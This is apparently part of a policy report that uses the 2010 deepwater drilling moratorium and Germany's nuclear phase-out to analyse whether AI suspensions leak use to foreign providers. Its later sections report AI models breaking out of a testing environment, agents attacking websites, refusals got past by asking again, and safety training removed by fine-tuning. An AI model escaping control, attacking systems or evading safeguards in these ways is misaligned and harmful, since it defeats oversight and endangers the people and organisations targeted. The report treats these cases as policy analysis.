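The moratorium sent some rigs abroad, but far fewer than its critics predicted. The government had suspended deepwater drilling by all companies after an accident at one of them. By September 2010, more than three months after the first order, 5 of the 46 deepwater rigs in the Gulf of Mexico had left. More left after the ban formally ended, while oil companies waited for permits.

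### An order within six weeks

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP off Louisiana, killed 11 people. The well leaked for nearly three months and released about 5 million barrels of oil. On 28 May, the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling. Two days later, officials told companies that "deepwater" meant water more than 500 feet deep. The order halted work on 33 rigs in the Gulf of Mexico and also applied to the Pacific.

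Salazar could act quickly because the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act lets his department suspend offshore activity that threatens serious harm to people or the environment. US officials have no comparable power over AI. The order applied to every company drilling in those waters, including foreign ones such as BP and Norway's Statoil.

The moratorium stopped only the drilling of new wells. *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), a report by several federal agencies, cites an industry count of 591 deepwater wells and over 4,500 shallow-water wells that could keep producing. Oil buyers therefore lost almost no supply at first.

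### Why a judge blocked it

Hornbeck Offshore Services, which owns supply vessels, sued on 7 June, and other service companies soon joined. Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on 22 June. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (2010), he accepted that the government could suspend drilling based on a rational reading of the evidence, but found that it hadn't justified such a broad order.

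The safety report behind the order discussed the risks of drilling beyond 1,000 feet and never mentioned 500 feet. It also didn't analyse the danger from the 33 rigs, most of which had passed an inspection since the accident. Officials showed no sign of having considered a narrower order, such as suspending each rig until it met the new safety rules. The report's summary implied that outside experts had endorsed the moratorium, but eight of them publicly disagreed with it.

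Feldman asked whether all aeroplanes are dangerous because one was. David Guest, a lawyer for the environmental group Earthjustice, used the same comparison to defend the moratorium. He said in Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* that if a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew the cause. Guest's argument is strongest when the fault may lie in a part that all the aircraft share. In May, the government hadn't shown that the same was true of the rigs.

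### The same rigs under a new definition

Salazar issued a second order on 12 July, 20 days after the ruling. It defined which wells it covered by their type of blowout preventer, a stack of valves meant to seal a well if oil and gas surge up it. The order applied to wells with a blowout preventer either on the seabed or at the surface on a floating rig or platform.

The Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* describes the 500-foot limit as a "shorthand proxy" for this equipment. At about that depth, drillers switch from rigs that stand on the seabed to floating ones. The memorandum calls the two definitions functionally equivalent, so the new order covered largely the same rigs.

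The main improvement was the evidence that other companies shared BP's problems. Only a few manufacturers made blowout preventers, and new tests had found faults in the ones on BP's relief wells. A congressional subcommittee had concluded that five major oil companies were no better prepared for a large spill than BP. Most of the available clean-up equipment was already in use, so a second spill could have gone largely untreated. Salazar also considered three alternatives, including early exemptions for lower-risk drilling, and explained why he rejected each. He gave little weight to the clean inspections because the Deepwater Horizon had passed its most recent inspections too.

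Drilling hardly resumed between the two orders, even though the court had lifted the ban. On 8 July, an appeals court refused to suspend Feldman's ruling because there was no sign that drilling was about to restart. Companies presumably didn't want to begin an expensive well that the government might soon stop again. The appeals court later declined to decide whether the ruling was correct because Salazar had already withdrawn the first order (Fifth Circuit's *Hornbeck v. Salazar*).

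### Lifted in October, with few permits

Salazar ended the suspension on 12 October, seven weeks early. By then, BP's well was sealed, clean-up equipment was available again and new safety rules were in place. But under the Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*, a company still needed approval for each well. It had to show that it could quickly get equipment to contain a blowout, and its chief executive had to certify that it was following the new rules.

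Some companies called the new rules a "de facto moratorium", according to IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*. In KPEL's *deepwater rigs leaving the gulf*, the president of a Louisiana industry association complained that seven rigs had left and 26 were still idle, and the radio station reported two permits since October. World Oil's *Regional Report* (2012) says companies had received only a handful of deepwater permits by April 2011, but activity was approaching its earlier level a year later. Much of the disruption lasted about a year, longer than the four and a half months of the formal ban.

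### Which rigs left?

Reuters' *FACTBOX-Deepwater rigs moved out of the Gulf of Mexico* (2011) lists eight rigs that had left or were due to leave.

| Rig | Move announced | Destination | Position in June 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean Endeavor | 9 July 2010 | Egypt | No return reported |
| Ocean Confidence | 12 July 2010 | Republic of Congo, later Angola | Due back in October |
| Marianas | 1 September 2010 | Nigeria | No return reported |
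| Discoverer Americas | 14 September 2010 | Egypt | Back since March |
| Ensco 8503 | 1 December 2010 | French Guiana | Contract until 11 August |
| Clyde Boudreaux | 27 January 2011 | Brazil | One-year contract from April |
| Deep Ocean Ascension | Not given | Mediterranean | Due to leave by the end of June |
| Ocean Monarch | 14 June 2011 | Vietnam | Due to leave later in 2011 |

By June 2011, one of the eight rigs that left had returned and another was scheduled to return. The owners announced at least three of the moves after the ban formally ended, when companies could apply to drill but rarely got permission.

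Senator David Vitter of Louisiana, who opposed the administration's policy, listed ten departures, according to the Pelican Institute's *Ten Oil Rigs Have Exited Gulf Since Obama Moratorium Went Into Effect*. Four of them aren't on the Reuters list: Stena Forth, Deep Ocean Clarion, Discoverer Spirit and Amirante. The two lists together name 12 rigs, about a quarter of the 46 in the Gulf before the accident. That share is probably too high, because Ensco 8503 and Deep Ocean Ascension were newly built and may not have been among the 46.

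The federal agencies estimated that the ban would put an average of 31 rigs out of work in the Gulf over six months, including 4 that had left the region. These figures imply that roughly 13% of the rigs displaced by the ban itself went abroad. This leakage rate was higher for the whole disruption, because more rigs left while companies waited for permits.

### Forecasts and measurements

Early forecasters assumed that many rigs would leave and nearly all the crews would lose their jobs. The Louisiana Mid-Continent Oil and Gas Association predicted 30,000 to 46,000 lost jobs, and an internal government estimate was 23,000. One investment manager predicted nearly a million over several years, although only about 110,000 people worked in oil and gas extraction and its support services in the Gulf states.

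In September, the inter-agency report lowered the estimate to between 8,000 and 12,000 temporary job losses. Conversations with rig companies had shown that most were keeping their crews. The report estimated that about 2,000 of 9,700 rig workers would be laid off or leave the region, and that spending on drilling would fall by $1.8 billion over six months. Dividing the $1.8 billion by $92,136 of spending per job gives about 19,500 jobs. The report counted only 40% to 60% of these because the ban was temporary and clean-up work was replacing some of the lost business.

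Knowledge Problem's *estimating job losses due to the deepwater drilling moratorium* objects that this last step was an assumption and accounts for most of the drop from the earlier estimate of 23,000. The objection is fair. There was new evidence that crews had kept their jobs, but the lower estimate's authors admitted they didn't know precisely how much to reduce the total.

*The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (Aldy, 2014), the best later study, uses difference-in-differences to compare the five Louisiana parishes (counties) that provided the most support for offshore drilling operations with inland counties in the Gulf states. Employment in the oil parishes rose by 1.2%, or about 3,000 jobs, relative to the inland counties. When Aldy added data from 2008 and 2009 to account for seasonal patterns, the effect was close to zero. Neither result fits the large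 losses analysts had predicted.

But these estimates combine the effects of the moratorium, the spill and the clean-up. BP spent over $8 billion on the spill response in the first three months of the moratorium, while spending on deepwater drilling fell by about $1 billion. The moratorium could have eliminated thousands of jobs that the clean-up replaced. Aldy's data also end in October 2010, before most of the wait for permits.

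Claims for help are a more direct sign of the harm to rig workers. BP put $100 million into a fund for people who lost their jobs because of the moratorium. In the first round, 347 people received grants, fewer than the crews of two large rigs. A second round helped 408 people in supporting jobs, such as caterers and shipyard workers. Some people who lost work may not have applied, but these numbers make mass layoffs on the rigs unlikely.

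Small suppliers probably suffered more than large drilling companies, which could pay idle crews to maintain and upgrade equipment. A small boat operator, for example, might run out of money within months.

### Why most rigs stayed

Moving a rig is slow, and the owner needs a customer at the destination. World Oil (2010) reports that the Ocean Endeavor left in July for a 250-day job in Egypt that would start in October or November. Devon Energy, which had hired the rig in the Gulf, paid $31 million to end its contract early, or about 107 days' rent at the old rate of $290,000 a day.

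Most oil companies had long leases on their rigs and had to keep paying for them while they were idle. The rigs' owners therefore still had an income, but the oil companies had a reason to find the rigs temporary work elsewhere. Statoil sent Discoverer Americas to Egypt for five months while keeping it under contract. Daily News Egypt's *Transocean rig leaving Gulf of Mexico for Egypt* reported that the rig was due back in March 2011 under an agreement that ran until November 2013. It returned on schedule.

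Companies' decisions also depended on how long they expected the ban to last. They told the federal agencies that they were waiting to see what happened but couldn't keep idle rigs and crews through a much longer moratorium. A rig that left for a year could miss the reopening, and Aldy suggests that officials' hints of an early end gave owners another reason to wait.

The oil field was also fixed in American waters, so anyone drilling there had to follow American rules, and the oil would still be there after the ban. The federal agencies expected the moratorium to reduce output by about 82,000 barrels a day in 2011, or 0.09% of world demand, but thought companies would produce most of that oil later. Refineries could meanwhile buy from other producers, many of them abroad. This shift to foreign oil is a second kind of leakage that rig counts don't measure, although it was tiny compared with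 the world market.

### What carries over to AI

An AI suspension could follow the same sequence of a quick order, a successful lawsuit and a narrower or better-explained replacement. The drilling case took 83 days from the explosion to the second order. Officials would need, from the start, evidence like that in the July memorandum. If they suspended models above a threshold of training computation, they would have to explain why that threshold was a reasonable proxy for danger. They would also need to show that several companies' models shared the problem, for example by testing the same jailbreak on each.

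A court defeat for the government would matter more with AI than it did with drilling. Drillers hardly restarted during the injunction, but an AI provider could restore a suspended model within hours, as Anthropic's quick return of Fable 5 suggests. Someone other than the provider might bring the lawsuit. In the Gulf, boat owners and shipyards sued before the oil companies did, and one of Anthropic's customers sued over the June 2026 order.

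AI models could stay suspended after the order formally ended if each one needed a new safety approval before it returned. Some users who had been willing to wait until the announced date would then switch to foreign providers. A government should include the approval period in any forecast of how many users will switch, and have enough staff to review the models quickly.

The small share of rigs that went abroad is a poor guide to how many AI users would switch to foreign providers. The moratorium let existing wells keep running, which makes it more like a ban on training new models than an order to switch off current ones. Users who lost a working model also wouldn't be tied to one place, as drillers were to the Gulf, and could move a simple task to a foreign provider within hours.

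Rigs are a closer match for the data-centre chips that a suspension would leave idle. However, the rig Ocean Endeavor needed months to start work in Egypt, while a chip could serve a customer there without moving.

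## Did Germany replace its nuclear power with imported electricity?

Imported electricity replaced only part of Germany's nuclear power. After Germany closed eight reactors in 2011, coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost output. When the last three reactors closed in April 2023, the country began importing more electricity than it exported, but mainly because foreign power was often cheaper. By 2026, with no reactors running, its electricity trade was almost balanced again.

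### Closures in 2011 and 2023

Germany had 17 reactors when a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011. The government took the oldest ones off the grid within days. That summer, parliament permanently closed eight reactors and set end dates for the other nine. Nuclear output fell from about 141 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2010 to about 100 in 2012. One terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, enough for roughly 300,000 German households for a year. The drop would have been larger, but two of the eight reactors had already been out of service for most of the time since 2007.

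Six more reactors closed between 2015 and 2021. The last three, Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2, were due to close at the end of 2022, but the government kept them running until 15 April 2023 because Russia had cut gas supplies. Their combined capacity was about 4 gigawatts (GW). At 90% of full power, they would generate about 32 TWh a year (4 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.9), close to what they produced in 2022.

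### Coal and imports after 2011

To find out what replaced the reactors, researchers need to know what would have happened if they had stayed open. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) estimates this from hourly power plant records. It uses machine learning to model how the other plants respond to demand and other conditions, and to predict what they would have produced with the reactors still running.

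Suppose the country needs 60 GW in a certain hour and wind and solar supply 10 GW. Other plants and imports have to provide 32 GW if the reactors supply 18 GW, and 40 GW if the reactors supply only 10 GW. The model predicts which plants would have run less with the higher reactor output, and repeating this for every hour gives a yearly total.

The paper covers the closure of more than half of Germany's nuclear capacity, including some reactors that shut after 2011. It finds that coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost output, while gas replaced a smaller share. It estimates the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution from burning fossil fuels.

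The three economists had published a higher estimate, about $12 billion a year, in a 2019 working paper. More than 70% of that cost came from roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year, which implies a value of at least $7.6 million per death. Halving that value would cut the total to about $8 billion. In both versions, the economists conclude that the closures cost more than they saved, even after counting the lower risk of a nuclear accident.

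The estimate of climate damage is easier to dispute. Under the EU's permit system, if German plants burn more coal, fewer permits are left for everyone else, so total European emissions may rise less than German emissions. This objection is weak for the years right after 2011, when permits were plentiful, and it does not apply to air pollution. A model of hourly operation may also miss slower effects. For example, investors might have built fewer wind farms if they had expected to compete with the reactors for decades.

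Throughout those years, Germany exported more electricity than it imported, but imports could still have replaced part of the lost nuclear power. For example, if Germany's net exports would have been 40 TWh with the reactors and were 30 TWh without them, the closures reduced net exports by 10 TWh.

### The trade balance since 2023

Germany became a net importer of electricity in 2023 for the first time since 2002, according to *Where do Germany's electricity imports come from?* (Schäfer, Buckley and colleagues, 2025). Net imports were around 10 TWh that year and rose sharply in 2024. The table uses Federal Statistical Office figures, as reported by the news sites osna.fm for 2024 and 2025 and Presse Augsburg (*Menge und Wert der Stromexporte steigen deutlich*) for 2026.

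| TWh | Imports | Exports | Net imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 81.7 | 55.4 | 26.3 |
| 2025 | 79.6 | 60.2 | 19.4 |
| January to September 2026 | 49.2 | 48.8 | 0.4 |

The energy regulator, which counts the trade slightly differently, put net imports at 21.9 TWh in 2025, down from 28.3 TWh in 2024 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Germany was a net exporter again in the first quarter of 2026, by 2.6 TWh. The regulator attributed this mainly to wholesale prices falling more in Germany than in most neighbouring countries, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutschland erstmals seit 2023 wieder Strom-Nettoexporteur* (2026).

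The closure of Germany's last three reactors can't fully explain its shift from net exporter to net importer of electricity. Germany had net exports of more than 25 TWh in 2022 and net imports of about the same amount two years later, a swing of over 50 TWh. The three reactors had produced only about 33 TWh a year. Over the same two years, German coal plants cut their output by roughly 70 TWh.

2022 is also a poor starting point for comparison, because many French reactors were out of service and Germany sent France more electricity than ever before, according to Handelsblatt's *Deutschland importiert seit April wieder mehr französischen Strom*. From mid-April 2023 the flow reversed on most days. This coincided with the German closures, but French reactors were also returning to service that year, so Germany would probably have bought more French power even if it had kept its own reactors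 running.

### How much of it was French nuclear power?

Nobody can trace electricity used in Germany to a particular French reactor, because power from many plants mixes in the grid and the European market determines how much each country buys or sells overall without pairing individual buyers and sellers. Even the supplying country depends on the counting method. If Norway sends 2 GW to Denmark and Denmark sends 2 GW to Germany, Denmark is the supplier based on flows across the German border, but Norway is the supplier based on each country's net trade, because Denmark sold only as much as it bought.

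Schäfer and colleagues compared several such methods using hourly data for 2024.

| Origin of imports, 2024 | Lowest estimate, TWh | Highest estimate, TWh |
|---|---|---|
| France | 14.6 | 20.6 |
| Denmark | 0.35 | 18.2 |
| Switzerland | 3.5 | 10.2 |
| Norway | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| All nuclear plants | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| All hydropower plants | 12.1 | 16.6 |
| All wind and solar plants | 7.5 | 22.2 |

France is a large supplier under every method, while Denmark's contribution ranges from almost nothing to more than 18 TWh. Rödl & Partner's *Electricity exchange balance Germany 2024* attributes around 48% of Germany's 2024 imports to renewables and around 28% to nuclear power. According to dpa-AFX, nuclear was still the largest single source of imports in early 2026, although renewables together provided just over half. France delivered 7.6 TWh in the first nine months of 2026, about a fifth less than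 a year earlier, according to Presse Augsburg.

### Why a net import doesn't prove need

European countries trade electricity according to what it costs to produce. *A data-driven merit order* (2025), a paper on German power prices, is named after the ranking of power plants by running cost, in which the cheapest run first and the others start only as demand rises. The ranking extends across borders as far as the power lines allow. If a German gas plant produces a megawatt-hour for €90 and a Danish wind farm can deliver one for €30, a German supplier buys the Danish power and the gas plant stays off. The Bundesnetzagentur lists cheaper electricity abroad among the reasons German generation fell 1.1% in 2024.

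Hourly data from Schäfer and colleagues show that a lot of German capacity could be idle during heavy imports. At 11 am on 18 August 2024, Germany and Luxembourg, which form one market zone, had net imports of 17.6 GW. Wind and solar left 30.4 GW of demand uncovered, so after imports the zone's other plants had to supply only about 13 GW. On the morning of 12 December, with hardly any wind or sun, those plants supplied about 48 GW by the same calculation. Some plants were probably under repair in August, but the 35 GW difference is twice the August imports.

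The December hour is stronger evidence that Germany depends on imports. It was importing 17.4 GW while many of its own plants were running, and generating all of that at home would have been expensive and perhaps impossible. A country can therefore have enough power plants for most of the year and still need imports on a dark, calm winter morning. The three closed reactors would have covered about 4 GW of those imports.

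In the first nine months of 2026, Germany imported and exported almost equal amounts of electricity, but it paid an average of €116 per megawatt-hour for imports and received only €87 for exports. It spent about €1.4 billion more on imports than it earned from exports. dpa-AFX's *Deutschland exportiert mehr Strom* (2026) explains that Germany tends to sell when wind and solar power are plentiful and buy when they are scarce.

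Germany could also generate more of its own power when imports fell. In 2025 its gas plants generated about 6.5 TWh more than in 2024, according to osna.fm, while net imports fell by 6.9 TWh. Renewable output hardly changed, from 257.1 TWh to 256.9 TWh (pv magazine, 2026), so gas probably replaced much of the imported power. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the regulator's review, SMARD's *Record high for solar generation in each quarter* (2026), shows almost no change in total generation.

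### Did Germany export its nuclear risk?

Germany still uses some imported nuclear power. Critics of the phase-out say that it closed its own reactors for safety and then bought nuclear power from its neighbours. In 2024, nuclear imports equalled 44% to 65% of the annual output of Germany's last three reactors. But Germany also imported French power before 2023, so only part of this amount was new.

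Buying nuclear power also doesn't add an equal amount of nuclear risk. French reactors have low fuel costs, so they run much of the time whether or not Germans buy the electricity. When German demand rises, the extra power may come from a gas plant in the Netherlands or a reservoir in Norway. German purchases could still make it more profitable to keep an old French reactor open or build a new one, which would matter more over decades than in any single year.

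Closing its own reactors did not remove all nuclear risk from Germany either. The Cattenom plant in north-eastern France is close to the border, and fallout from a serious accident there could reach Germany. Germans now face less risk than when their country had 17 reactors, but they have no direct control over how France runs its plants.

### Did renewables fill the gap?

Supporters of the phase-out say that renewables and lower demand replaced most of the nuclear power, and the totals over 15 years support this claim. The figures below are rounded and cover all German power plants, including those that factories run for their own use.

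| TWh generated | 2010 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 140 | 0 | −140 |
| Renewables | 105 | 290 | +185 |
| Coal, gas and other | 390 | 210 | −180 |
| Total | 635 | 500 | −135 |

Renewables grew by more than nuclear power shrank. *Electricity generation in Germany in 2025* (Burger and Gandhi, 2026) puts output from wind alone at about 132 TWh that year, nearly as much as all the reactors produced in 2010. Total generation fell by 135 TWh, but Germany also used roughly 100 TWh less electricity, so trade covered only the remaining 35 TWh or so as the country went from net exporter to net importer.

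These totals are consistent with Jarvis's finding that coal and imports replaced the reactors. Germany was subsidising wind and solar power before Fukushima and would have built much of it anyway. If the reactors had stayed open, the new wind and solar farms could have replaced coal sooner. The closures therefore probably kept coal plants running longer, even though coal use fell over the whole period.

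There is no equally good estimate of what Germany would have done since 2023 if it had kept its reactors running. The last three would have produced about 24 TWh in the first nine months of 2026, which Germany might have used to import less, burn less gas and coal, or export more. Its nearly balanced trade shows that it can manage without large net imports over a year, but the closures may still have affected trade.

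### What carries over to AI

A count of foreign AI use during a suspension, like the German trade balance, would not show whether domestic supply was insufficient. If many American companies switched to Chinese models, domestic fallback models might still have been able to do the work. The companies may have switched because the Chinese models were cheaper, as German suppliers bought Danish power because it was cheaper than running their own gas plants. In that case, a government could reduce leakage by making the fallback models cheaper, without lifting the suspension.

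Germany also had 12 years between its first and last closures to build wind and solar farms and adjust to lower nuclear output. A three-month AI suspension would give domestic companies no time to develop replacements, so they would have to rely on existing fallback models.

A country can stop producing nuclear power or AI services at home and continue to use them from abroad. A nuclear accident happens at the reactor, so a German household doesn't bring that risk home by using French electricity. Some AI risks also depend on where a provider runs its systems, but others depend on where the user is. If a criminal in Ohio uses a Chinese model to attack a local hospital, the harm still occurs in Ohio, even if the model runs on servers in China.

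## Does leakage defeat the safety purpose of a national suspension?

Leakage can defeat a suspension meant to keep a dangerous capability from attackers. It matters much less if officials want to stop one suspect system or gain a few weeks to repair a flaw. If they want to slow an international race, the money and time that foreign developers gain matter more than the number of users who switch.

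### The break-even rule

Suppose that each unit of use carries a risk r on the suspended systems and a risk s on the foreign ones. A unit could be a million requests, and the risk could be the damage that officials expect from them. An order that displaces 100 units removes 100r of risk at home. If 30 of those units move abroad, they bring back 30s. Total risk therefore falls only if:

leakage rate < r ÷ s

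If foreign use is twice as risky as domestic use, the break-even leakage rate (r ÷ s) is 50%. Leakage was exactly 50% in the earlier example of three domestic firms with no fallback models, so that order would leave total risk unchanged. If foreign use is half as risky, the break-even rate is 200%, so the order would lower total risk even if every user went abroad.

Fallback models may also carry some risk. If each unit of use carries risk r on the suspended systems, s on foreign systems and f on fallback models, the order lowers total risk only if leakage rate × s + fallback rate × f is less than r. Suppose a quarter of the displaced use goes abroad (the leakage rate), half goes to fallback models (the fallback rate) and the rest stops. If foreign use is twice as risky as use of the suspended systems and fallback use is a quarter as risky, the remaining risk is 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.25, or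 62.5% of the original.

### When the average misleads

As in the earlier example of translators and programmers, the overall leakage rate can differ widely from the rate within a particular group. Suppose 10 of 1,000 users are attackers, and 9 of them switch to foreign models that are just as useful to them. If overall leakage is 20%, the order removes only 10% of the danger, not the 80% one would expect from the overall rate.

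The rule also assumes that halving use halves harm. This is wrong if the first successful attack does most of the damage, as it might with a self-spreading program. The table shows the probability that at least one attacker succeeds when each has the same independent chance of success.

| Each attacker's chance of success | 1,000 attackers | 500 attackers | 100 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
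| 0.1% | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 1% | Over 99.9% | 99% | 63% |

If each attacker has a very small chance of causing a disaster, an order that stops 90% of attackers removes about 90% of the risk. But if there are 1,000 attackers, each with an independent 1% chance, the same order leaves 100 of them and a 63% chance of disaster.

The rule also omits later effects. Foreign developers may spend their new income on better models, which could raise the risk long after the order ends.

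### Stopping a system that may pursue its own ends

If officials suspect that a model deceives its operators or tries to escape their control, the danger lies in that particular model. Once the provider has switched off every copy, users who move to a different model don't bring the danger back. If no foreign model has the same fault, s is zero for this risk and the leakage rate doesn't matter.

Foreign models might have a similar fault, however, because developers use similar training methods. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Unlike some American models in the summer, it didn't try to breach other companies' websites. If a foreign model does have a similar fault, millions of new users would give it access to more email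 accounts and company software.

Copies of a suspended system that keep running inside the country, including any the developer still uses internally, threaten this kind of suspension more directly than leakage does. Officials should therefore check that every copy is off before putting much effort into keeping users away from foreign services.

### Keeping a capability from attackers

Attackers can replace a suspended model with a foreign one of the same ability. The best evidence on foreign models' abilities concerns hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore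 puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The lag between closed and open-weight models limits how long a suspension can deny a capability to attackers. If a closed model has been on sale for three months when the order arrives, an equally capable open-weight model might follow one to four months later. Suspending a newer model gains more time, as with Fable 5, which was only three days old when Anthropic withdrew it in June.

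But AISI warns that these figures may not hold for the newest closed models, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought unusually large improvements in April. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 supports this warning. The scores below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
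| Average steps completed in a 32-step network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Judging by the models' capabilities alone, an attacker who had to switch from a leading American model to Kimi K3 would be much less dangerous. But the American models were tested with their safeguards off, while Kimi K3 helped with attacks even with its safeguards on.

The provider of a closed model can scan requests, ban suspicious customers, improve its safeguards after a new jailbreak and withdraw the model. According to AISI, a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. The model's own refusals are a weak replacement. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. If an attacker uses a foreign company's own website instead, the company can still monitor and ban users, but it may have little reason to report them to the American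 police.

We can use the network attack to roughly combine ability and safeguards. Suppose, in line with the test results, that the strongest closed models have a true success rate of 65% and Kimi K3 has one of 10%, and that nothing blocks attacks that use Kimi K3.

| Attacks that the closed model's safeguards block | Success rate on the closed model | Success rate on Kimi K3 | Break-even leakage among attackers |
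|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 10% | None up to 100% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 10% | None up to 100% |
| 90% | 6.5% | 10% | 65% |
| 99% | 0.65% | 10% | 6.5% |

The better a model's safeguards are, the weaker the case for suspending it to stop attackers. If the safeguards block more than about 85% of attacks, an attacker who switches to Kimi K3 becomes more dangerous. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported, but attackers would presumably try other techniques. The 10% figure for Kimi K3 is also uncertain, and the simulated network had no active defenders.

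The table may also exaggerate the danger because it ignores attackers' choice of model. Kimi K3 was already available, so a skilled attacker who still used a closed model presumably found the closed model more useful. Suspending it would leave that attacker with a less useful tool. The order would mainly increase the danger from people who had used the closed model out of habit and then discovered that an open one refused less. The provider would also lose the chance to catch attackers who had underestimated its monitoring.

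Price is unlikely to keep many attackers away from open-weight models. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Some attackers were already using foreign models before any suspension. Ding and Anderson cite the security company CrowdStrike's finding that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. An American suspension wouldn't affect these attacks, so they wouldn't count as leakage.

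### Does restriction push use out of sight?

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative can move risk instead of reducing it. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects some users to turn to unauthorised tools and others to providers not bound by Western rules. Authorities would then see less of what people do with AI. The paper mainly covers limits on open-weight models, but the argument also applies to suspending closed ones. In the break-even rule's terms, Gomes expects both the leakage rate and s to be high.

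The evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not how many do. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips in about seven months, and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders. In the survey, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees used prohibited AI tools. An organisation counts towards the 69% even if only a few of its employees broke the rule, so the figure is a poor measure of the share of use that continued. The smuggling case does not show how many buyers gave up.

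Gomes also points out that closed models are less secure than they look. Researchers removed the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. This vulnerability raises r, which makes suspending a closed model more worthwhile. The experiment used an old model in 2024, so it is weak evidence about today's safeguards. OpenAI could also ban a customer it caught doing this, while the developer of a downloaded model couldn't.

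The paper's practical advice is stronger than its prediction. Gomes thinks monitored cloud services with subsidised access could keep more people where authorities can supervise them. Cheap fallback models would have a similar effect during a suspension. They wouldn't satisfy attackers who need the best hacking ability, but fewer ordinary companies would switch to a foreign system, leaving less innocent traffic to hide the attackers.

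Maldonado's proposed test, which requires the government to show that a dangerous capability isn't already available abroad, fits this purpose well. It would be a poor test when the system itself is suspect, because a model that resists its operators is no safer if a Chinese model is equally good at programming.

### Gaining time for a repair

A suspension can give a provider time to fix its own model. Fable 5, for example, came back with a new filter after about 18 days. Leakage doesn't stop engineers from building a filter, but it adds risk while they work, and some users who leave may never return.

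Suppose the repair takes four weeks and the order displaces 80 users, who each create a risk of r per week. Twenty of them move to foreign models that are twice as risky, and the others use safe fallback models or stop. Weekly risk falls from 80r to 40r, so the suspension prevents 160r of risk compared with leaving the model on sale during the repair. The repaired model then carries a quarter of the original risk. If five users stay abroad, each creates 2r per week instead of 0.25r, which adds 8.75r per week in total. About 18 weeks after the repair, this added risk offsets the reduction from the suspension.

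A government can delay that point by shortening the repair or by persuading users to come back. It could also leave the model on sale if doing so would not delay the filter. But if one month of exposure could cause irreversible harm, a suspension may be worth a small increase in risk afterwards.

The repair may instead be to other people's software. AISI says that the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones gives defenders time to prepare before attackers have similar abilities without the same safeguards. Suspending closed models doesn't extend this period if foreign developers continue at the same pace. Defenders may even get less done in that time, because they lose some of their best tools for finding flaws.

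Leakage can improve safety. A bank that switches to the foreign model GLM-5.2 to check its own software lowers risk, even though it adds to the leakage rate. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off the attack by OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Decoder. A regulator that blocked foreign models for everyone would need to leave defenders an equally useful alternative.

### Slowing a race

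A suspension could slow a race towards more powerful AI only if it covers development, because companies could otherwise train their next models on the chips it leaves idle.

Governments that pause development fear that a rival will overtake them. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a race between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader finishes in 18 months.

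If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. It gets 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader, and this source dries up as the gap closes. In the simple version of the model, with constant research speeds:

catch-up time = ln(1 + cG ÷ a) ÷ c

G is the capability gap between the leader and the follower, a is the follower's monthly progress from its own research, and c is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time imply that cG ÷ a is about 3.9. At the start, the follower therefore makes almost four times as much progress by learning from the leader as it does through its own research.

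The formula can also show what leakage might do. Income from new customers could let the follower buy more computing power. Gan assumes that four times the computing power doubles the speed of research, which gives these results:

| Change for the follower | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Twice the computing power for research | 10 months |
| Four times the computing power | 8.2 months |
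| Half as much learning from the leader | 16.3 months |
| Four times the computing power and half as much learning | 10.3 months |

A Chinese developer would probably earn less from new users than the number of requests suggests, because it charges low prices. Export controls also make chips scarce in China, so the developer couldn't quickly turn the extra income into more computing power. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the largest Chinese training runs use roughly 2 × 10^25 operations.

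Withdrawing American models would also make them harder to copy. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of training on Claude's answers, and the table suggests that a follower could lose more from reduced copying than it gained from extra sales. Nobody knows how much Chinese developers depend on such copying, so it is unclear whether a suspension would help or hurt them overall.

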